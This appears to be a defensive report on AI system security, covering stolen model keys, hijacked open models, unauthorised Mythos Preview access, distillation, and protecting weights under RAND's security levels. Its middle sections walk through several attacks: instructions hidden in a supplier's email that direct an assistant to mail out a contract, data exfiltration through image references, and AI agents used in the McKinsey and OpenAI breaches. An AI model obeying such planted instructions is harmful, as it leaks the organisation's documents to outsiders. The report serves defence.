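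Google also recommends giving each key access only to the models its application needs, so that a key from a simple tool can't run the most expensive ones. It advises companies to treat any unapproved activation of an AI service as a serious security incident. An alert for this is easy to get right at a company that doesn't use AI, because any request is suspicious. At a company that uses AI heavily, an alert would probably catch a sudden burst of 500,000 calls but miss the small test requests that came first.

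### Open models on the internet

The invented company runs its model on its own servers, so no developer would bill it for tokens. But if it left the server open to the internet, strangers could use up its processor time. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found many requests to language models in the logs of a honeypot (a decoy server), all asking the question in his title. He thinks the senders were looking for open models to use, not necessarily to exploit.

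Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that a larger honeypot run by the security company Symantec received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to identify models, try stolen keys or find exposed settings files, so the number measures how much people search, not how many models they hijack. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* reports that another decoy received a similar number, 113,000 requests in a month, of which only 23% were aimed at AI services.

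Symantec's decoy also captured the full instructions of an attack program whose operators had mistaken the decoy for a working model. They wanted the model to plan an attack that would find new targets, break into websites, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request described about 74 tools. The decoy ran none of it, so how well the program works is unknown.

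If the hijacked model is open-weight, the intruder gains only free computing and the use of someone else's network address, and there is no provider to ban the account. Requiring a login on the model's interface or blocking outside connections would keep such intruders out.

### The unauthorised users of Claude Mythos Preview

Some accounts can run a model that an intruder couldn't get access to just by paying. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 40 technology companies and other institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work. According to Tech Brew (2026), the company said it would not make this preview generally available.

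Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using the model that same day. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic. The group used this person's access and guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past practices, which it knew about from data that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published. Members showed the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration, according to *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026). They had reportedly kept to simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention.

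Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. It did not confirm how the group got in. An executive at another security company said, second-hand, that the users had "reportedly" only changed a model name. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models as well. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation, so it is unclear what the contractor's account was meant to allow and whether anyone else used the same route.

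None of these accounts suggests that the group copied the weights. Anthropic had restricted the preview because of what people might do by sending it requests, and the group could do that without the weights, so stronger protection for the weights file would have made no difference. If Bloomberg's account is right, P included whatever the contractor was allowed to use, and Q added a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public.

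The most direct remedy is for the developer's server to check every request against a list of the models that customer may run. An outsider then can't run a model just by knowing its name or address. This check would not have stopped the intruders if the contractor's account was authorized to use Mythos Preview. In that case, Anthropic would have needed to tie access to a named person and device, so that the worker couldn't share it, and to look for one account being used from several places. An alert based on the content of requests would probably have missed intruders who were building websites.

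The number of approved users also matters. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access. Suppose there were 2,000, each with an independent 0.1% chance per year of sharing or losing a login. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but he offered no evidence beyond how easily the Discord group got in.

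### Copying a model's abilities by asking it questions

A company can use ordinary inference access to build a competing model by distillation. It sends the original model f a large number of inputs x₁, x₂, … and collects the answers yᵢ = f(xᵢ, W). It then adjusts the weights V of its own model g until g(xᵢ, V) is close to yᵢ. The company never sees the original's weights W. Unlike a thief with the weights file, it has to pay to train its model, and it ends up with an imitation that is good mainly at the kinds of task covered by the inputs.

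Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Their requests focused on coding, tool use and reasoning.

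The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, over periods that Anthropic put at weeks to months. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a rate limit on each account would not have stopped the copying. The cost would not have stopped it either. At $15 per million tokens, 16 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $240,000, before counting the inputs.

How much the copiers gained is less clear. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the improvement "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify it precisely. The three developers had not replied to Fox when it published. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation. The NSA, CISA and FBI have since made a broader one in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation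 Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and dates the activity to at least late 2024. Google saw a different mix of copiers in 2025, when the attempts it blocked came from private companies and researchers around the world, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

The copiers' methods make identity checks difficult. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers it accused went through resellers. An AI company that checks a reseller carefully may still learn nothing about the reseller's customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. The US agencies also describe services that hide details about the user, premium subscriptions shared among teams,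 and software that switches to another route when one is blocked.

Anthropic responded with stricter verification for the types of account it considered risky, including educational and start-up accounts, and with systems that look for coordinated activity across many accounts. These systems address the right problem, because the pattern is visible only when the accounts are examined together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's newer methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

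That would be a large improvement, but the estimate is Anthropic's own and may leave out copying that the company fails to detect. Such a cut would reduce the 16 million exchanges reported in February to between 160,000 and 1.6 million. Even the lower figure is slightly more than the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

### Fine-tuning through a developer's service

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private version on them, and the customer can then run that version but not download it. Its answers are f(x, W + Δ), where Δ is the change that training made to the weights. The customer influences Δ without seeing W, and everyone else still uses the original model.

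Being able to fine-tune a private version of the model is a stronger privilege than sending queries. Training on harmful examples could weaken that version's refusals for every later request, whereas a jailbreak has to work each time someone uses it. Fine-tuning is a weaker privilege than full write access to the weights, because the developer still chooses the training method, can test the resulting model before anyone runs it, and can keep its classifiers in place.

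Some defences are more useful here than on a stolen copy because the developer controls training. Booster, for example, did well only when training steps and harmful data were limited, and a thief can ignore those limits. A fine-tuning service can enforce the limit on steps exactly and the limit on harmful data roughly, by screening customers' uploads, although it will miss harmful examples that look innocent.

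A company that uses such a service should separate permission to fine-tune a model from permission to run one. An application that only answers questions doesn't need a key that can start training. If an intruder steals a key that can start training, revoking it may leave the intruder's version of the model in the company's account, so the company should also check for versions that nobody approved. If the company fine-tuned a model on private records, it should also protect query access to that model, because an intruder with a stolen key may be able to extract fragments of those records.

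## How far an intruder can go from an AI application into the rest of the organisation

A stolen model key lets an intruder run a model at someone else's expense. A stolen login to an assistant can be far more useful to the intruder, because the assistant may also have access to the organisation's files and accounts. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an intruder can read, change or spend from one compromised point.

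In an ordinary company, contracts are in a document store, salaries in a payroll program and messages in a mail system, each with its own logins and permissions. An intruder who wants all of them has to get into each one. An assistant saves employees the trouble of going from system to system, and it can save an intruder the same trouble. It usually brings together

- conversations, in which employees paste drafts and discuss matters they may never have filed anywhere;
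- an index of passages copied from documents in other systems;
- stored credentials that let the assistant use those systems;
- the power to act, for example by sending an email or changing a file.

An AI application's stored conversations are a new asset, and they accumulate quickly. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes three databases that Sears Home Services, a US repair business, left online without passwords. They contained 3.7 million transcripts from its AI chatbots and voice agents and 1.4 million audio recordings, some of them hours long because recording continued after the call ended. A stranger could have read the names, addresses and phone numbers in these records without querying a model.

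### McKinsey's Lilli

In 2023 the consulting firm McKinsey launched Lilli, an AI assistant that answers questions from the firm's internal research. McKinsey's more than 43,000 employees send Lilli over 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent with no login to attack Lilli. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent gained read and write access to the entire production database within two hours. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the attack cost $20 in tokens.

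The agent began with Lilli's API documentation, which was public and listed over 200 endpoints. Twenty-two didn't require a login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. Each request to it consisted of named fields, such as a field called "query" with the value "courier contract". The programmers had taken the standard precaution against SQL injection for the values, but their code pasted the field names straight into the database command. An attacker could therefore put a command where a field name belonged. The database's error messages repeated the field names, which helped the agent work out the structure of the command and retrieve live records over the course of 15 attempts.

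CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages stored as plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million indexed passages. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. Wharton counts 95 writable system prompts, while CodeWall describes them as 95 configurations across 12 types of model. An attacker could have rewritten the prompts with one database command, perhaps to remove Lilli's guardrails or to insert confidential information into answers that consultants might paste into documents for clients. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed any prompts.

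McKinsey confirmed the vulnerability and told The Stack it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. That finding doesn't cover employees' accounts or search histories, some of which CodeWall says its agent read. But CodeWall says staff discussed client work in the chats, so anyone who read many of them would almost certainly have seen client information. Both accounts could be true if the agent counted most of the records without opening them.

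*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an independent commentary, finds the vulnerability credible but the scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or attack commands, and did not distinguish what its agent could reach from what it read or copied. The commentary also questions the two-hour figure, because this kind of injection usually extracts data slowly. The claim about files is especially unclear, since Realtid's *Expert lyckades hacka McKinsey*, a Swedish summary of *Financial Times* reporting, mentions a large number of file names linked to documents, not the documents themselves. Repetition elsewhere adds little evidence, since AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* lists only CodeWall's own report.

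McKinsey's confirmation is good evidence that the flaw existed, and CodeWall's account is reasonable evidence that its agent read some live data. Stealing millions of messages and rewriting prompts were possible, but nobody demonstrated either.

The first control to fail was the login requirement on those 22 endpoints. The permissions of the database account behind them should then have limited the damage. A program that saves searches only needs to add rows to one table. If its account could do nothing else, an attacker could have filled that table with junk but could not have read the chats or changed the prompts. CodeWall's description implies that the account could do far more. Better refusal training would have made no difference, because the agent never had to persuade Lilli's model to do anything.

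### From OpenAI's help forum to its private code

rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, describe how they got from OpenAI's public help forum into its private code on 25 July. These are the online names of Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, who work for the security company Hacktron. They took a longer route than CodeWall's agent:

1. The forum ran on Discourse, software made by another company. When someone uploaded a photo in HEIC, a format that iPhones use, Discourse passed it to an image library called libheif. The installed version lacked a fix for a memory error.
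2. The researchers made an image that exploited this error, which let them run their own programs on the forum's server.
3. People signed in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts, so the server had access to their sign-in tokens. These tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees.
4. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's private code on GitHub. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can accept or reject.

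The hackers showed that they had reached the code by opening a pull request to add a line to a documentation file, which nobody accepted. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that they could also read files in the repository, and that OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes.

It is less certain what else they could have reached. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, the researchers said they could have read users' ChatGPT conversations and entered any apps those users had connected, such as email and Slack. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that the repository held algorithmic secrets but was not thought to contain model weights. A thief might therefore have copied the kind of know-how that RAND's specialists sometimes value more than a single model, without getting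 a model they could run.

In this case, the first control to fail was the handling of uploaded images. The server opened strangers' photos with an outdated library, in an environment where an attacker could use a malicious photo to take over the forum. Discourse's fix included a sandbox for image processing.

The second failure was OpenAI's, because controlling a forum shouldn't give anyone control of its users' ChatGPT accounts. Chen is right that anyone who can run programs on the forum's server already controls the forum. But the forum only needed to know who had signed in, and didn't need a token that could act for that person elsewhere. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, relays Hacktron's point that a break-in at any other service using the same sign-in would have had the same result. He recommends separate identities for the forum and for OpenAI's products.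 Users would then need a second account, whereas a token with fewer permissions lets them keep one. OpenAI chose to narrow the tokens' permissions, and revoked the affected tokens and sessions.

The intruders stopped of their own accord at about 15:30 UTC, so it is hard to credit any control with stopping them. Their line stayed out of the code because someone had to accept the pull request first, but they weren't trying to get anything past a reviewer. OpenAI confirmed its fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the intruders' first report and nearly 17 hours after they took over the forum. It later paid them $6,500 for the sign-in flaw and noted that its bounty programme excluded testing of the forum.

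A long route offers little protection. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, told CBS News that the work would have taken him two to three months without Anthropic's Claude. With Claude, the team needed less than three days.

### The blast radius at the invented company

Suppose a company's AI assistant reads an index of 2 million documents through one service account that can open them all. An intruder with that account's password can read every document, and one with only an employee's session may still be able to read many of them by asking the assistant the right questions.

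Now suppose that the document store checks every request against the employee's own permissions, which cover 40,000 documents on average. One stolen session then exposes

40,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 2%

of the index.

An intruder who can choose which employee to target will reach more documents than the average. If 50 of the 5,000 staff could each open a million documents and everyone else about 30,000, the average would still be about 40,000, but a session belonging to any of those 50 would expose half the index. The company should monitor those accounts most closely.

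The damage also depends on how long the stolen session lasts. Software usually proves that a user has logged in by sending a token, and the token works until it expires or someone revokes it. If an intruder fetches r documents an hour for T hours, and the account may open N documents, the number read is at most

D = min(N, r × T).

At ten documents a second, r is 36,000. The table gives D for a one-hour token and a 90-day token, assuming the intruder steals each one as soon as the login service issues it and nobody revokes it.

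| How the assistant reads documents | One-hour token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| One service account | 36,000, chosen from all 2 million | All 2 million, after about 56 hours |
| Each employee's own permissions | 36,000, chosen from 40,000 | All 40,000, after about 67 minutes |

With one-hour tokens, both intruders read the same number of documents, but the one with the service account can choose the most valuable ones in the company. The one-hour limit wouldn't stop a faster intruder with that account from copying all 2 million documents, which would take 33 minutes at 1,000 a second. The employee's permissions would still limit the other intruder to 40,000. The long token also lets an intruder read whatever employees write over the next three months.

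A one-hour token, like a short-lived model key, gives little protection if the intruder can get another, and an intruder who acts at once may need only a few minutes. Hacktron's researchers controlled the server that people were signing in to, so they could probably have kept collecting new tokens. Codex already used short-lived GitHub tokens for its tasks when the security company BeyondTrust found that a malicious command could expose them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026).

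Some attacks work without stealing a token. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, describes a flaw, since fixed, that let an attacker create a malicious ChatGPT link. If another signed-in user opened it, the attacker's code could read that user's private data or act on their behalf within their session.

Short-lived tokens can also interrupt work. Software can renew them without bothering the employee, but if the login service fails, everyone loses access within an hour. A long task may stop partway through if the program running it can't renew its token.

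### Human approval for outside email

The email tool lets an intruder send documents out of the company or write to its customers in its name. For example, an outsider could hide instructions in a supplier's email that tell the assistant to find a contract and send it to an outside address. The outsider can't see the assistant's answers, so they gain nothing unless the document leaves the company. If a person has to approve every message to an outside address, they may notice the contract and the unfamiliar recipient.

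Requiring the employee's approval does much less against someone who has stolen the employee's session. This intruder can copy documents straight from the assistant's answers, without emailing them. If the request for approval appears in the same session, the intruder can approve it. To prevent that, the company would need to send the request to another device, such as the employee's phone.

If staff sent 1,000 outside emails a day through the assistant and each approval took 20 seconds, approvals would take about 5.6 hours of working time a day. People who approve hundreds of harmless messages will also stop reading them carefully. If the company required approval only for messages with an attachment or a new recipient, and these made up 5% of the total, approvals would take about 17 minutes a day. But the assistant could then send a plain-text summary of a contract, unchecked, to a familiar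 supplier whose mailbox an intruder controlled.

Intruders can also get data out without using email. In the attack Willison describes, the malicious code could send private data out of ChatGPT through a reference to an image, so a rule about email would not have stopped it.

### Giving each part fewer permissions

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. At the invented company, the email tool could send messages but not read mailboxes, and the search service could read documents but not change them. OpenAI made a change of this kind after the Codex flaw. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* reports that on 30 January 2026 OpenAI limited the GitHub tokens' access and strengthened its protection against malicious commands.

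The main drawback of limiting permissions is that someone has to work out what each part needs and check again whenever a feature changes. If the permissions are too narrow, tasks fail for reasons that users can't see, and an administrator in a hurry may grant a broad permission and forget about it. An employee can also undo the work by connecting their mail, chat and code to an assistant in case they need them one day. An intruder in that employee's account then gets all three. SecurityWeek quotes BeyondTrust's warning that coding agents are live environments with access to sensitive credentials, which is a good reason to disconnect any service the agent isn't using.

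### Checking permission on every call

A document store has to check that a user may see each document they request, not just that they have logged in. CodeWall says its agent combined the injection in Lilli with a second flaw, an insecure direct object reference, to read individual employees' search histories. A program has this flaw when a user can get any record by supplying its identifier, because the program doesn't check whether that user may see it.

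These checks usually add little delay. If a search finds 50 passages and each check takes two milliseconds, the employee waits an extra tenth of a second. Keeping the permissions up to date is harder. If the index copies them from other systems once a night, someone who loses access to a document in the morning may still find it through the assistant that afternoon.

Answers can be worse if the software checks permissions after choosing passages rather than before. If it picks the ten best passages and then removes those the employee isn't allowed to read, it may remove all ten and leave the model with nothing to work from, even if the eleventh would have answered the question. Checking permissions first avoids this, but the software has to check many more passages. The company also can't save an answer written for a manager and reuse it for a junior colleague who asks the same question,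 unless the colleague is also allowed to read every document used to write it.

No check can correct a permission that was set wrongly. A colleague may have shared some of the 40,000 documents with the whole company by mistake. Employees might never have come across these documents in a folder, but the assistant will find them for anyone who asks about their subject, including an intruder.

### Keeping prompts apart from user data

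A company can keep its system prompts in a separate store that the live application can read but not change. A flaw in the search feature might then expose conversations, but it would not let an intruder rewrite the prompts used for all 5,000 employees. Wharton recommends keeping earlier versions of prompts, checking for unauthorised changes and being able to reverse them. After a breach, it advises companies to ask what data was lost and whether anyone altered the model's behaviour.

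CodeWall claims that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. According to *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, this is too absolute, because a database can record changes if its owner has turned on logging for them. Keeping prompts in a separate store makes those records easier to use, since any change outside the normal release process is suspicious.

With this protection, a team that could once correct a bad instruction in a minute has to wait for a release. Users also write some of the instructions. CodeWall counted 384,000 AI assistants on Lilli, and if employees wrote the instructions for most of them, no team could have reviewed them all. McKinsey could still review the instructions that apply to everyone and let each personal assistant use only its owner's permissions. Shared assistants are harder to secure, because one employee's instructions may run with a colleague's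 permissions.

### Limiting network connections

Network rules can stop an intruder who has reached one part of the system from connecting to the rest. The invented company could allow only the search service to connect to the document index, and could block the model's server from connecting to the internet.

A flaw in ChatGPT shows why internal connections need limits too. SecurityWeek reports that a researcher named Krut used a crafted web address to make ChatGPT query an internal service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The service issues access tokens to software running on Azure, and Krut could have used one to reach the cloud infrastructure OpenAI was using. Blocking the service's address for ChatGPT's web fetcher would probably have stopped the attack. It might also have broken legitimate software on the same machine that needed the tokens, so OpenAI might have had to run that software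 separately from the fetcher.

Blocking internet access removes useful features. An assistant with no outside connection can't look up a parcel on the courier's website, so someone has to keep a list of permitted sites and handle requests to add more. An attacker can also exploit a permitted site. In the attack Willison describes, OpenAI's rules let ChatGPT's web page load scripts from only a handful of domains, including YouTube, and the researchers found a YouTube address that would send their own code back to the page.

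## Barriers between an intruder and the weights

An intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop at the invented developer is inside the company's network, but she doesn't have the model yet. She has to find the 1 TB file, get permission to read it, get the key if the file is encrypted, and move it to her own machine. The developer can put a barrier at each step. How strong the barriers need to be depends on who she is and who is paying her.

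### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

RAND's 2024 report sorts attacks into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the skill and resources behind them. Each class includes the abilities of the ones below it. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack that a system could probably stop. RAND based both scales on interviews with about 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government.

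| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the protection it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls and a log of who used them |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Storage on servers only, never on staff devices, and monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
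| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

RAND also lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff, planting a job candidate and seizing the building with soldiers. Specialists rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an ordinary technology company. Eight routes were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may not have considered them.

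Guarding the main copy of the weights well doesn't help if an intruder can take a second copy from a poorly protected backup server. RAND therefore recommends several independent layers of security, rising from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. Its ratings may also be out of date, because AI models can now do some of the work that made an attack hard. The team that broke into OpenAI through its help forum said Claude had cut months of work to days. A criminal group in 2026 might therefore manage some attacks that the specialists expected only from states.

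### A separate network for the weights

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft of the standard, version 0.1. It is meant to defend against an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

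The draft's main example is a hypothetical developer close to automating its own AI research. Because its best model is worth more in its own laboratory than as a product, the developer can cut the protected network off from the internet entirely. It couldn't serve its paying customers from such a network, so the draft isn't a plan for protecting a model on public sale.

The protected network contains smaller "Weight Enclaves", which hold the only machines that may read the weights directly. Each enclave must fit in one building. Programs must be tested and signed before they can run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers work in the wider network and send requests to the model in the enclave. An intruder who takes over a researcher's machine could therefore run the model, but would have no direct access to the weights file.

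A hardware device limits how fast data can leave each enclave. For larger transfers, staff have to carry encrypted drives.

The draft concentrates on measures that a developer can't arrange quickly. Protected rooms need shielding against radio leaks and entrances with two interlocking doors, which are much easier to include during construction. AI chips need security features that take years to develop, so the developer has to negotiate with chip makers before they settle the design. The developer also has to set up a system for vetting and monitoring the people who will handle the weights, which private companies may not be able to do well enough without government help.

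According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), and developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. The task force wants prepared developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

### How long it takes to move a terabyte

A limit on outgoing data, or egress limit, works because a model is a very large file. If S is the file's size in bytes and b is the limit in bits per second, copying the file takes

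t = 8S/b seconds.

The table applies this to the developer's 1 TB file and to a version that a thief has rounded to half the size.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 TB | 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 46 days |

Ordinary compression, such as zip, would probably shrink the weights by much less than half, because trained weights look fairly random. Rounding each weight to half a byte halves their total size, but the thief has to do it on a machine inside the enclave.

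Sending the file in pieces may avoid an alarm for large transfers, but it reduces the total time only if the limit applies to each machine separately. In that case, ten servers that can each send 10 Mbit/s could move 1 TB in 22 hours, so the limit has to cover all traffic leaving the enclave. It also has to be built into hardware, because an intruder with an administrator's account could raise a limit set in software.

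A suitable limit depends on how long an intruder could go unnoticed. RAND warns that most of the well-resourced, stealthy intrusions that security engineers call advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. To make copying 1 TB take two years, the developer would need a limit of

b = 8S/t = (8 × 10¹²) ÷ (6.3 × 10⁷) ≈ 127,000 bits per second.

At four bytes per token, that leaves room for about 4,000 tokens a second. This might be enough for a research group, but a popular public service would need far more. If the developer's customers received a million tokens a second, their answers would take up 32 Mbit/s. An intruder who used all of that could move 1 TB in less than three days, but customers would notice that their answers had stopped. An intruder who hid the data in 1% of the traffic would need about 290 days.

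Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their limit assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where that isn't true. They also suggest sending out less, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from each answer.

RAND's specialists argued heatedly about limits like these. Some thought they would be extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work. Judging by the arithmetic, either side could be right, depending on how much text the system has to send out.

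An egress limit also does little to protect small secrets. At 1 Mbit/s, an intruder could send out a 1 MB document describing the model's design in eight seconds.

The limit also doesn't affect someone who walks out with a copy, since 1 TB fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The draft standard therefore requires at least two authorised people to be present in a protected area at all times, and a fully vetted employee to escort everyone else. RAND's SL5 measures include rigorous device inspections. The encrypted drives that staff carry between enclaves also need protection, because a thief with both a drive and its key has the model without using the network.

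### Keeping the weights hidden from the machine's administrator

Encryption can protect the weights in storage and while crossing a network, but a program has to decrypt them to use them. On an ordinary server, an administrator can then read the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to create a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read.

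Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could run a model this way. (Pattern Labs is a security company now called Irregular.) The paper sets out design principles and does not claim that Anthropic's own servers follow them. In one version of the design:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a separate key service.
2. A server starts the program that will run the model inside the protected area, and the hardware computes hashes of the program's code.
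3. The hardware signs a statement containing these hashes, called an attestation, together with a new public key from the program.
4. The key service checks the attestation. If the program is an approved one, the service sends it the key to the weights, encrypted so that only that program can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

Customers can also encrypt their requests so that only the program inside can read them. That program still has to work with unencrypted weights and requests, because methods for computing directly on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models.

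On a server that keeps the weights in a protected area, root access shouldn't let an administrator read them, so a flaw that did would be a privilege escalation.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. An approved program might contain a bug that lets a malicious request take it over. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting everyone involved inspect the source code. Each party can then build the program independently and check that the result matches the version in use.

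The developer also has to trust the company that made the hardware, the tools that built the program and whoever controls the key service. The key service is probably the easiest of these to attack. If a cloud provider runs it, an intruder with the developer's cloud administrator account could find the encrypted weights and add herself to the policy on who may decrypt them. Running the key service inside the protected area would prevent this, and SL4 and SL5 effectively require it. But this is hard to build, partly because some protected areas have no permanent storage for a key.

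Several other attacks remain possible:

- An intruder may work out secrets from side effects of the computation, such as its use of the processor's cache, or tamper with the hardware physically.
- If the key service still accepts an old version of the program with a known flaw, an intruder can run that version and exploit it.
- Someone can steal an unencrypted copy left over from training, which the protected area never covered.
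- A thief can take the encrypted file now and keep it in the hope of getting the key later.

Large models are also harder to protect because they run on many processors at once. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the AI processor as a single device and leave out the connections between processors, which the developer's 1 TB model would need constantly. The draft SL5 standard requires encryption on these connections. Thiergart and colleagues also find gaps in current chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, for example, memory protection depends on a protected area in the host computer's main processor, and commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

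Confidential computing also does nothing to stop someone with a stolen API key from sending requests to the model.

### Two approvals and a short access list

A developer can also reduce the number of people who can copy the weights, and require two of them to approve each copy. Suppose each person on the access list has an independent 1% chance per year of turning against the company or losing control of their account. The table shows the chance that an intruder gets enough accounts to copy the weights within a year.

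| People on the access list | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |

Requiring a second approval cuts the risk to about a tenth when 20 people are on the list, but helps only modestly when there are 200. The real benefit is probably smaller, because one attack could compromise two people at once, for example through a flaw in the company's login system.

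RAND's specialists disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile.

The developer's servers have to load the weights whenever they restart, often at night, and waiting for two engineers to approve each load would delay the restart. The developer therefore gives a software account permission to read the file. An intruder who controls that account may be able to avoid both approvals. Approvals and confidential computing can work together here. Two people can approve the program that loads the weights once, and the key service can then release the key only to that program.

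### Where OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to a Reuters summary in Daily Sabah, the *Financial Times* attributed this to two people familiar with the matter and cited security assessments that warned of potentially catastrophic misuse. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

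If the report is right, the two companies could stop many criminals but could not count on stopping an ordinary operation by a leading state-backed group, let alone a top-priority one. RAND did not design its levels as a formal standard with a pass-or-fail test, so two assessors might rate the same company differently. A single rating can also obscure uneven defenses, since a company could have strong limits on outgoing data but weak vetting of staff.

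Anthropic's account of its security is broadly consistent with the newspaper's. In 2025, Anthropic described its protections for weights as a defence against non-state attackers. These protections included limits on outgoing data and approval by two people. Its next detailed account came in a risk report published on 14 August 2026, which covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

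*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, says Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says no leading AI developer can currently stop such attackers. Anthropic's report lists ten controls, including hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts and a list of programs that are allowed to run. Anthropic attached caveats to six controls but removed the caveats from the public version, so outsiders can't tell which controls are incomplete.

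Anthropic also expects protecting the weights to get harder. It is adding computers at providers whose security varies, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to extract a model's abilities through distillation and other methods.

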